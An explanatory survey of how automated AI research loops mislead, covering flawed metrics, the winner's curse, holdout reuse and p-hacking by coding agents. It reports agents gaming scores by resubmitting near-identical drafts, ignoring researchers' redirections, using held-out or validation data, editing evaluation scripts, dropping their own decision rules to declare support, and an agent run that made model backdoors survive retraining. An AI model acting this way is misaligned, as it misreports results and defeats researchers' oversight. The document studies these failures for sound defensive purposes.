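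Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean example, and they chose a task where it was likely to happen, so it doesn't show how often averages mislead. The remedy also requires deciding in advance which regions must not get worse. With enough regions, some will decline by chance under any change, and a system that is allowed to decide afterwards which declines matter could defend almost any candidate.

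### Do people prefer the higher-scoring model?

Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, compared an autoresearch score directly with human preferences. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes 50 experiments in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve the training of a small language model. The training data was pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had moved the model towards the labelled answer. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition, because it has not moved towards either answer.

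After eight hours, the best version the agent had kept scored 0.492, so by its own metric the training had made the model slightly worse. A researcher then asked the same Claude model, in conversation, to review the experiments and suggest something new. It proposed training only a small set of added weights (an adapter) and using only the pairs with a clear winner. Those changes, and a follow-up with a larger adapter, produced much higher scores and took about five minutes of the researcher's time. Claude had mentioned adapters in its notes around the tenth experiment, but it never tried them in the remaining 40.

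In all, 305 people made 1,507 blind comparisons between the answers of five models:

| Model | Metric | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | – |
| Default training | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Agent's best unaided version | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| Adapter and filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| Larger adapter, same data | 0.648 | 59.7% |

The metric was useful for finding large improvements. The two versions that scored well above 0.6 were also the only two that people clearly preferred to the untrained model. The evidence that the metric disagreed with people's preferences is weaker. The 52% figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. An overall ranking based on all the comparisons put the smaller adapter first, although the larger one scored higher on the metric. But when people compared the two directly, the larger one won 52.1% of the time, which is effectively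 a tie.

Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's preferences over the four trained models. With only four models, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The scores and preferences were also for different versions of the models, since the scores came from the short search runs and people judged versions that Prolific had retrained for about an hour each.

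Prolific's explanation is that GPT-4 produced the labels, so the metric measures agreement with GPT-4, which tends to favour long, highly structured answers. The breakdown in Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* partly fits this explanation. People chose the answer from the lower-scoring model in 60% of comparisons on emotional messages but only 29% on personal advice. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the higher-scoring model's answers were 39% longer where people agreed with the metric and only 23% longer where they disagreed.

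The metric also has a simpler gap, which may matter more. It measures which of two existing answers a model favours, without testing anything the model writes. Asked for a haiku about autumn, the top-scoring model produced a long poem that repeated the same stanza over and over, a fault the metric could not have detected. All three people who compared this poem with the short one from the agent's unaided version preferred the short one.

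### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI-safety organisation, gave groups of Claude agents three tasks in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In each run, four to six agents worked in parallel for up to about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. An automatic evaluation scored each submission and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the agents could read each other's work.

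The first task was to teach a language model artificial bundles of ideas, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when it saw only some of them. The score was accuracy on held-out data, counted only if the model stayed coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But questioning the agents mid-run revealed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and optimised directly against the held-out score. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions to get a lucky score.

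Arcadia judged that these lapses didn't spoil the run as a whole. But the final score is less trustworthy because some agents had used the held-out data in their search, and the rising curve didn't show that they had.

The second task was to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a model and make it survive further training without harming the model's general abilities. The evaluation applied one fixed round of further training and checked whether the backdoor was still there. This test was too easy, and the agents reached the top of the scale almost at once. They then built harder tests, with stronger attempts to remove the backdoor, and used them to find a method that made backdoors survive ordinary retraining. Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three runs.

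This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent's own metric can be better than the one it started with. When Arcadia repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again found that the test was too easy, built stronger attacks and tried similar methods.

Arcadia attributes this to the agents having no score left to raise, which freed them to pursue the purpose of the task. The task probably helped too, because its aim was clear and a stronger attack is plainly a better test of whether a backdoor survives, so the agents could easily see how to improve the metric. They did so only after they could no longer raise their score on the original. If the fixed test had been a little harder, they might have spent the whole run tuning their backdoors to survive that one test.

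The third run had no such clear test. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI-safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and judge models scored the drafts. The judges were inconsistent, giving the same text 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another. The agents soon noticed and began resubmitting near-identical drafts until random variation in the scoring produced a high mark, a practice Arcadia calls lottery-farming. After about 150 submissions, little had changed in the post except its wording and the order of its sentences.

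The researchers tried to stop the resubmissions by asking the agents to try new things, changing the weights in the score and supplying a draft that a human colleague had been writing. Each time, the agents adjusted briefly and then went back to resubmitting. They followed their original instruction to maximise the score over the later requests. A rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result, though some agents did real work for a while. One restarted with an empty memory and began collecting data from an online forum for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

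Arcadia acknowledges that fixing the essay's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, since the agents could have inferred that honest inquiry wasn't the point. But score farming can also happen without a one-sided essay or a judge model. In a developer's hobby project, Claude Fable had 20 attempts at a program that redraws pictures as polygons, and its instructions said that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Its last 13 attempts reran the same algorithm with different random seeds to get a lower error on the validation pictures.

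### Letting the system revise its objective

A fixed metric can go wrong, and agents can sometimes devise a better one, so perhaps revising the metric should be part of the search. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) point out that scientists' criteria for success change as they learn about a problem, and argue that an automated system should improve its objective along with its solutions. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) proposes a similar approach, with three levels of automation that give scientists different ways to steer the choice of objectives.

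Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 3-SAT, a classic puzzle in computer science. Each puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A solver must find values that satisfy every condition. Agents running GPT-5.2 wrote new solvers, while another agent wrote new objectives for ranking them. The system ended up with 414 solvers and 42 objectives, including the first objective, which a person had written.

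It combined the objectives by a weighted vote:

1. Each objective ranks all the solvers.
2. For every pair of objectives, the system calculates Kendall's τ, the share of solver pairs that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
3. Each objective i gets a weight proportional to max(τ̃ᵢ, 0) × 0.9^a, where τ̃ᵢ is its median τ with the other objectives and a is its age in rounds. Objectives that mostly disagree with the rest get no weight, and older ones count for less.
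4. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

A further agent reviews the objectives from time to time and can raise or lower their weights.

The vote did correct one clear mistake. The human-written objective estimated how a solver would perform on problems with 2,000 variables by extrapolating from smaller ones. It ranked one solver second out of 414, although nobody had tested that solver beyond 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd. The vote's top-ranked solver had already handled 1,810 variables. On new problems with 2,560 variables, it needed less than 1/38 as many steps as a carefully tuned version of the original.

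The voting system compares less favourably with a fixed objective. Zhang and colleagues compared searches by "reach", the largest problem size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 problems within its budget. The starting solver had a reach of 453. With the human-written objective held fixed, one run got to 2,560 and produced the fastest solver in the study, while another stopped at 640. The voting system got to 1,280 in a comparable run and 1,810 in the original, larger search. Zhang and colleagues see voting as the steadier option, which is a reasonable guess, but there were too few runs of each kind to establish it.

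Agreement between objectives is also weak evidence that they are right, because the same model wrote almost all of them and a shared misconception would easily win the vote. One group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the voting weight, and 90% after the reviewing agent's adjustments. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest more varied sources.

To keep its revisions honest, a system needs a check that it can't change. Zhang and colleagues had two such checks. People chose reach as the measure of success and held it fixed, and the final tests used newly generated problems. They also kept the agents away from the evaluation code. In earlier trials with fewer restrictions, agents had drifted from their goal, edited the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

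Even so, the check was not fully independent. The agent that wrote the objectives could see the schedule of problem sizes and budgets used to measure reach, and its later objectives increasingly rewarded reach itself. Reach also missed part of the aim. The researchers had asked for an algorithm that efficiently solves hard, large 3-SAT problems, but they measured reach only on "planted" problems, which a generator builds around a known solution. On hard problems without a planted solution, the solver that the vote ranked first needed about 124,000 steps, against 71,000 for the tuned original. It was faster on an easier set, so it did improve on the original, but on a narrower range of problems than the researchers had asked for.

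A revised metric needs a justification that refers to the aim and would make sense to someone who didn't know which candidate the metric favoured. Scoring the earlier candidates under both the old and new metrics makes it easy to spot a change made to rescue a favourite. Arcadia's backdoor agents replaced their test with a harder one that their own best work might have failed. That kind of change is much easier to trust than a new metric under which the current favourite wins.

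## How repeated trials turn noise into apparent gains

A score from limited data is noisy, even when the metric matches the aim exactly. Any single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many is probably too high, because picking the highest favours scores raised by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Automated loops are especially prone to it because they can try hundreds of changes and keep whichever scores best.

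### The best of many scores

Suppose the question-answering system's true accuracy is 70%, meaning that it would get 70% right over all the questions its users might ask. Its score on a random sample of 500 questions will usually miss that figure by a little. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the miss, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2.05 percentage points.

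Now suppose an agent tests 200 variants, each also with a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the 200 scores will on average be 2.75 standard errors above the true accuracy. The top score should therefore be about 70 + 2.75 × 2.05 ≈ 75.6%. The agent would report a gain of more than five points that would vanish on fresh questions.

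| Variants tested, all truly at 70% | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 50 | 74.6% |
| 200 | 75.6% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% |

Picking the best of ten useless variants inflates the score more than half as much as picking the best of 200. The log of a 200-variant run would also look like steady progress. The k-th score has a 1/k chance of being the highest so far, so a loop that keeps every new best would keep four or five of the 200 useless changes, each apparently better than the last.

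These figures are too high for most real searches because the variants all answer the same 500 questions. If the sample is easy, all the scores rise together and no variant gains on the others. When the errors of each pair of variants have correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best variant is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If two variants are each 70% accurate and only one of them is right on about a tenth of the questions, their errors have a correlation of about 0.75. That halves the lead, so the best of 200 such variants should still score about 72.8%, almost three points above its true accuracy.

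Randomness in the scoring itself doesn't cancel in this way. Arcadia's agents could get a high score by having near-identical drafts scored repeatedly, because the judge's errors differed each time.

### How large the inflation is in practice

Measured inflation is often modest. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated model searches on 58 classification datasets. It compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that validation data would have picked. The difference was 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. The latter is about a fifth of the standard theoretical bound of 1.30 points.

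The overstatement is somewhat larger in prompt searches. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. On average, the best prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when they chose and scored it on the same questions than when they chose it on half the questions and scored it on the other half. The team's own estimate of the overstatement is 1.0 to 3.1 points, but they measured it against a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, so part of it is a real difference between the best prompt and the rest.

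The inflation can also account for the whole apparent gain. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had a coding agent search for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models, and the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A single hidden model is a small test, though the agent also had very little data to search on.

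A loop can make real progress and still accept many useless changes. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and the loop kept the best proposal if it beat the current program on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of roughly 390 accepted changes (19%) brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Yet the final programs were 7.04 points better than the starting one, and scores on the fixed examples overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. The useless changes are therefore tolerable for someone who only wants a better program, but a bigger problem for a paper that claims each accepted change works.

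When no large improvement is available, noise can determine almost everything the loop does. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) had small language models revise their own instructions for solving school maths problems, keeping any edit that raised the score on 40 questions. The models' answers were partly random, so the scores fluctuated. Each run accepted 13 to 21 edits on average, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on 120 fresh questions. The weakest model lost about five points of accuracy. Some of the edits that showed no gain may have helped slightly, since 120 questions are too few to detect small improvements reliably, but the loop was clearly mostly following noise.

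*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence against this concern. Its Claude-based research agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred rounds each, and validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. However, the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and most had 20,000 or more. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points on 5,000 examples and 0.2 on 50,000. The agents also started from basic code, which left room for large real gains. The risk of mistaking noise for a gain is greatest late in a search on a small dataset, when the remaining improvements are smaller than the noise.

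### A choice of metrics adds more chances

If the agent may also choose the metric, each variant gets several chances to look good. Suppose a change has no real effect and the agent tests it on k independent metrics, counting any p-value below 0.05 as a success. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^k.

If a change has no real effect and each metric is tested independently at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one metric looks significant is 5% for one metric, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Testing 20 useless variants on five metrics makes 100 comparisons, and if these were also independent, at least one would look significant more than 99% of the time.

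Metrics calculated on the same outputs are rarely independent. Retrieval recall and accuracy, for example, tend to rise together because fetching the right passage helps the system answer correctly. If ten metrics were perfectly correlated, testing all ten would be equivalent to testing one, and the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5%. Real metrics are usually partly correlated, so the chance falls between 5% and the figure for ten independent tests.

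Testing several outcome measures produces extra false positives even when the measures are moderately correlated. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.50. A researcher who tested each measure and their average, and reported whichever worked, would find a significant result 9.5% of the time. The false-positive rate rose to 60.7% when the researcher also used three other common freedoms: collecting more data if the first result was not significant, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. An agent can do much the same by running more seeds, adjusting the analysis or leaving out a dataset.

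### Choosing after seeing the results

The false-positive rate can rise even if the agent runs only one test. Suppose it compares the changes in two independent metrics and tests only the larger change at the 5% level. If either change would have been significant, the larger one will be. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the agent had tested both metrics, although the log contains only one test.

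Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain the general problem. If a researcher fixes the choices in an analysis in advance, such as the measure and which cases to exclude, the test has its stated error rate. If the choices depend on the data, the error rate depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken's invented example is a study comparing how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths test when the questions are about health care and when they are about the military. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and an effect found only in women would fit too, since women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher could run only one of these tests, in good faith, and still have had several ways to find an effect that fit the theory.

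The timing of a choice therefore matters. Agent Laboratory favoured the shape metric arbitrarily, but this did not raise the false-positive rate because the choice came before there were any test scores. Pre-registration enforces the same order by requiring researchers to fix the metric before they collect the data that will decide the result.

### When the selecting model sees the test scores

Research pipelines also choose which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores influence that choice. For each system, they took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test result, and so on down to the worst. They then made a second version in which they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. The candidate with the best validation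 results now had the worst test score. The systems chose from each set ten times, which gave 200 choices per condition:

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist-v2: original | AI Scientist-v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
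| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the candidate with the worst validation results when the test scores were in their original order, but it did so in 49% of trials when that order was reversed. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%, though it still chose the candidate with the best validation results more often than any other.

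This happens because both systems can calculate test scores before they choose between experiments. The language model that chooses reads those scores along with the plan, the code and the other results. Nothing stops it from favouring a high test score, which is an obvious sign that an experiment is promising. Once the model selects on test scores, the test data serve as validation data, and the winning experiment's score is again the best of many. A pipeline could prevent this by running the test only after the choice is made.

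The experiment doesn't show how much the bias inflates results in real papers, because the reversed candidates had contradictory results that would be rare in practice. Usually, the experiment that does best on validation also does well on the test. The 200 trials also came from only 20 projects, so they carry less information than 200 separate projects would, but that can't explain a jump as large as 0% to 49%.

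### Holding data back

The most direct way to correct for the winner's curse is to score the chosen system once on a holdout that the search did not use. If none of the 200 variants was really better, the winner's expected score on the holdout is 70%, however high it scored during the search.

A holdout leaves less data for the search. Setting aside 250 of the 500 questions would raise the standard error on each half to 2.9 points, so the search would also become noisier. When evaluations are limited, a larger validation set also reduces the number of candidates the search can try. In *RoboPhD* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser limited to 1,500 evaluations could try about seven candidates with 200 validation examples, or about 13 with 100. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons, four of them with an autoresearch loop, so in these cases the benefit of trying more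 candidates outweighed the extra noise.

The holdout must also exclude material used in training. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026) is a developer's account of building a song recogniser for live concerts with an AI agent. The data first consisted of pairs of performances, and no pair appeared in both the training and the held-out data. But the same performance could appear in one training pair and a different test pair, so some of the test material had already been used in training. The developer later grouped recordings by performance and by show.

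Information from a holdout can also get into a system without anyone copying a data file. If the developer sees that the recogniser often confuses two songs, adds a feature to separate them and runs the holdout again, the holdout has shaped the system it is supposed to test. The same is true if an agent reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version. Starting a new copy of the code or asking a different agent to rerun the test doesn't undo this. The recordings are still useful for debugging or for an unrelated question, but they can no longer independently confirm the performance of that recogniser or versions built from it.

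### Limiting what the search can learn

Limiting submissions gives the agent fewer chances to get a high score by luck, but the limit has to be strict to make much difference. If errors are independent, cutting the number of scored variants from 200 to 10 lowers the expected inflation only from 5.6 points to 3.2. A limit that strict also leaves the agent with far less feedback to learn from.

Another option is to make each answer less informative. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each model they submitted beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores. They seem to have needed little of the missing detail, probably because the useful changes were large enough to detect from a yes or no.

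If the agent sees only yes-or-no answers, it is also possible to calculate how quickly the validation data become less reliable with reuse. The agent's later models can depend on the data only through the sequence of answers, and the number of possible sequences is limited. With 50 submissions, only one sequence leads to the first improvement, since the first model always counts as one, while about 14 million lead to a seventh. A guarantee has to hold for all of these sequences, so it gets weaker as the search goes on. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

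None of this works if the agent can open the validation file. When the same team gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 new best validation scores were more than 10% better than the matching holdout scores. Many of these agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

### Repeated seeds and required margins

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. Repeating an experiment with several seeds and averaging the results reduces the luck of any one run. If σ_r² is the variance between runs and σ_q² is the variance due to which questions are in the set, an average over s seeds has variance

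σ_r²/s + σ_q².

Running more seeds reduces the variation between runs, but not the error that comes from testing on a particular set of 500 questions. A system that does well on those questions will keep doing well on them however often the agent reruns it. Extra seeds also take time, so an autoresearch loop that completes 100 experiments a night would complete 20 if it ran each one five times.

The number of seeds has to be fixed beforehand. Keeping only the best seed gives chance another way to inflate an agent's result, and adding seeds until the result becomes significant is nearly as bad. Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers who started with ten observations per group and tested again after adding each new one, stopping when they found a significant effect or reached 50 per group. They found a significant effect 22% of the time when there was none.

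A loop can also require a minimum gain before it keeps a change. Suppose the owner of the question-answering system wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any useless variant among 200, and each variant differs from the original on about a tenth of the questions. Dividing the 5% equally among the 200 tests means requiring a gain of about five points. That would reject most lucky variants, but usually also the change that fetches 20 passages, even if its three-point gain is real.

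ZayxShawn uses a more flexible test based on betting. The test uses only the questions where the old and new versions differ. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new version wins and by 0.5 each time it loses, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test can stop early when a change is clearly good, but it misses some small gains. In one trial with about 18 points of improvement available, the loop with this test gained 14 points on average, while the loop that kept every higher score gained all 18. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so 200 useless changes could produce up to ten false acceptances on average.

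### How a holdout wears out

A margin that protects a whole search has to grow as the search reuses the same data. Sun and colleagues built a method, REUSE, that tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and divides a total error budget α among all the comparisons that could arise. With K candidates per round, a comparison in round t, after p accepted changes, gets a share of

α × w_t × v_p / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)),

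where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p accepted changes could be spread over the earlier rounds. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) keep the total within the budget.

Suppose the owner uses the 500 questions to test one candidate per round, with half of a 5% budget going to this test, and each new version differs from the current one on 50 questions. In the first round, a new version needs to win 35 of those 50, for a net gain of four points. In round 200, after five accepted changes, even a version that won all 50 would fail. The 500 questions can then no longer confirm an improvement from a change that affects 50 questions, so the owner needs a new set.

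In the forest experiment, this strictness barely reduced the improvement. REUSE accepted no useless changes in 30 runs, and its programs improved by 7.02 points with 2,000 examples, against 7.04 for the loop that kept the best. Dividing the error budget equally also avoided useless changes, but those programs improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE did better partly because it accepts weaker evidence in the early rounds, when large improvements tend to come. With 10,000 examples, the programs improved by 6.90 points under equal division and 7.19 under REUSE, so the choice of rule mattered much less with more data.

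REUSE guards against the worst case, and Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary searches make validation data unreliable more slowly than that. But an owner can't tell from the validation score alone how unreliable the data have become. The song recogniser's developer therefore relies partly on future concerts. Each one provides a single test of the current version, and it becomes development data as soon as someone uses the result to change the next version.

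## How the wording of a request changes the reported conclusion

An agent that measures the right thing and analyses it correctly may still have to decide how strong the evidence must be to count as support. If the request doesn't set that standard, the agent chooses one, possibly after seeing the results.

In the earlier case, a changed question-answering system got 360 of the 500 questions right and the original got 350. If the two differ on 50 questions, the changed system is right on 30 of them and the original on 20, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. An agent that counts any higher score as an improvement will report an improvement, while an agent that requires a p-value below 0.05 will report no detectable difference.

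### The design layer and the verdict layer

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) divides an analysis into two layers. The design layer covers the choice of data, variables, statistical model and robustness checks. The verdict layer covers the rule that turns the estimates into "supported" or "not supported", and an accurate report of its result. Variety in the design layer is often useful because it shows whether a result depends on one debatable choice. But if the verdict rule can also vary, an analyst with many estimates can choose among several conclusions.

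Consider an invented study of whether immigration reduces support for six social policies. Five of the six estimated effects are negative, and two of those five are statistically significant. The last column assumes that immigration has no effect and that the six tests are independent:

| Rule for declaring support | Verdict | Chance of declaring support by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At least four estimates are negative and significant | Not supported | Under 0.001% |
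| At least one estimate is negative and significant | Supported | 14% |
| At least four estimates are negative | Supported | 34% |

Answers from one survey are correlated, so the real error rates would differ. The strictest rule would also miss many real effects. But a reader who sees only the word "supported" can't tell which rule produced it.

Agents make it easy to run dozens of versions of an analysis, and *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) argues that deciding what to conclude from them then matters more. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026), the political scientist Pepinsky describes using Claude Code and similarly expects a paper drafted with it in ten minutes to be statistically correct but probably wrong in its interpretation.

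### One hypothesis, many analysts

In a many-analysts study, separate teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In an earlier study of this kind, 73 research teams tested whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent did 20 independent runs under each of three prompts, using international survey data and country-level statistics.

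In every run, the agent first wrote a plan of up to 750 words, then carried it out and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. The instructions told it not to tune the results. They listed eleven things the plan had to specify, from the target population to the sensitivity analyses, but the list did not include a rule for reaching the verdict.

The standard prompt contained only the task. A second version added that the agent was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. A third told the agent to explore defensible alternative analyses and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

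Under the standard prompt, both agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, close to the human average. Serafin Grundl's comparison of agents with human economists also found similar median estimates, with more extreme values among the humans (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, 2026).

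Claude Code declared support in 2 of its 20 standard runs and Codex in 3, much like the human teams (8 of 72). The standard prompt may have made the agents less likely to declare support, because it told them that an earlier study had found no general effect and that their goal was to test whether this finding was robust.

### An instruction to look for support

The third prompt had a large effect on Claude Code's verdicts and a small one on its estimates:

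| Agent | Prompt | Estimates that were negative and significant | Runs declaring support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Standard | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Standard | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The rise in Claude Code's significant estimates is small enough to be chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest real change. The jump from 10% to 90% in its verdicts is far too large to be chance.

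Claude Code changed its methods as well as its conclusion. For example, the share of its models using ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, fell from 60% to 22%. Yet the new models gave much the same spread of results. A standard run already contained about ten negative and significant estimates among its 53, so an agent looking for support could cite those without finding more. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

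Codex's verdicts barely changed when the prompt asked for more negative effects. Its share of positive and significant estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction wasn't steering Codex's choice of statistical models, because the prompt had asked for more negative effects. But Codex could also have searched for supporting results by dropping contrary ones. The fall may be due to chance, and it doesn't settle whether the instruction influenced Codex's choices.

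Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people are harder to steer. Even without such an instruction, the teams' conclusions were only weakly related to their estimates. Across the 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

### Why the agent's own rules gave little protection

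Some of Claude Code's plans did include a decision rule, such as requiring at least four of the six policy estimates to be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in its verdicts mainly to leaving such rules out. Their counts suggest that this was a small part of it. The figures for plans with a rule follow by subtraction from the totals:

| Claude Code's plan | Support under the standard prompt | Support when told to select supporting results |
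|---|---|---|
| States a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| States no rule | 2 of 9 | at least 10 of 12 |

Only three more plans lacked a rule under the third prompt than under the standard one. (The difference is four if 12 standard plans had a rule, the count given elsewhere in the paper.) If plans with and without a rule had kept their original rates of support, the third prompt would have produced about three supporting verdicts in total. It produced 18, at least six of them from runs whose plans contained a rule.

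Part of the explanation is that Claude Code stopped using the rules it had written. Under the standard prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, against 2 of 20 under the third prompt. In one run, it introduced a rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. In another, its plan called for a test on a combined index of the six policies, but the result was not significant, so Claude Code based its verdict on a looser count. In a third, it loosened the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

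The rules may also have been easier to satisfy. Claude Code read the instruction to favour the hypothesis before it wrote its plans, and only two of them used the demanding rules that count significant estimates, down from six. A rule written before the analysis offers little protection if its author knows which answer the user wants and can ignore the rule later.

### A stated belief without an instruction

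The prompt that gave the agent a belief had much less effect. The average estimate for each agent moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. A difference as large as Claude Code's would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The experiment rules out a rise close to the jump to 90%, but it could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 percentage points.

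Alizadeh and colleagues also say that the belief reorganised the agents' methods, but the evidence for this is weak too. Claude Code tended to include more countries, while Codex tended to add controls for fixed differences between countries and years. However, no shift in any single choice was statistically detectable, and the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other.

People's own beliefs were associated with a somewhat larger difference in estimates. The one-third of human teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third. But two of the 24 teams in each group declared support, so the difference in estimates did not appear in their verdicts. The comparison with the agents is also uneven, because the researchers held these views themselves, whereas the agents got theirs from a sentence in a prompt.

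Some evidence suggests that a hint about the expected result can be enough to make an agent search across models. In a preliminary account in the newsletter causalinf, an economist describes giving agents the same minimum-wage task with slightly different hints about the expected effect. Claude Code's work diaries show it running a model, looking at the result and saying it will try something else. The account gives no rates, and trying another model is sometimes the right response to a bad one. Still, it suggests that the result for immigration may not hold for every task.

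### Refusing one request and accepting its equivalent

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex to test coding agents on four published papers that had found no significant effect. The PyPI documentation for *p-hacking-skills*, a program that audits searches for p-hacking, summarises the experiment.

When a request openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called it misconduct, so the estimates did not change. When the request presented the same search as a legitimate statistical exercise, both agents complied and wrote programs that tried many combinations of analytic choices and ranked the results by significance. An estimate picked this way tends to overstate the true effect, a bias known as the winner's curse.

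Asher and colleagues' result is compatible with Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that estimates barely moved, because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates from a run, while Asher and colleagues' reworded request asked for one estimate, chosen for its significance. An agent with 53 estimates can report the most extreme one without changing the other 52. In both studies the damage came from selection. Claude Code selected a reading of its results in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, and both agents selected a number in Asher and colleagues' study.

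The studies' results differ more clearly for Codex, which complied with the reworded request in one study and barely changed its verdicts in the other. The later study used a newer model, a different task and different wording, any of which could explain the difference.

### Do agents p-hack without being told to?

The claim that research agents p-hack often and on their own initiative rests partly on the older systems. Library Learning Space reported on a talk in which Nihar Shah, one of Luo's co-authors, said that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 made up data and p-hacked. The systems favoured candidates with high test scores without being prompted to, which supports the p-hacking charge, but they chose between two metrics arbitrarily, with no sign of deliberate misuse.

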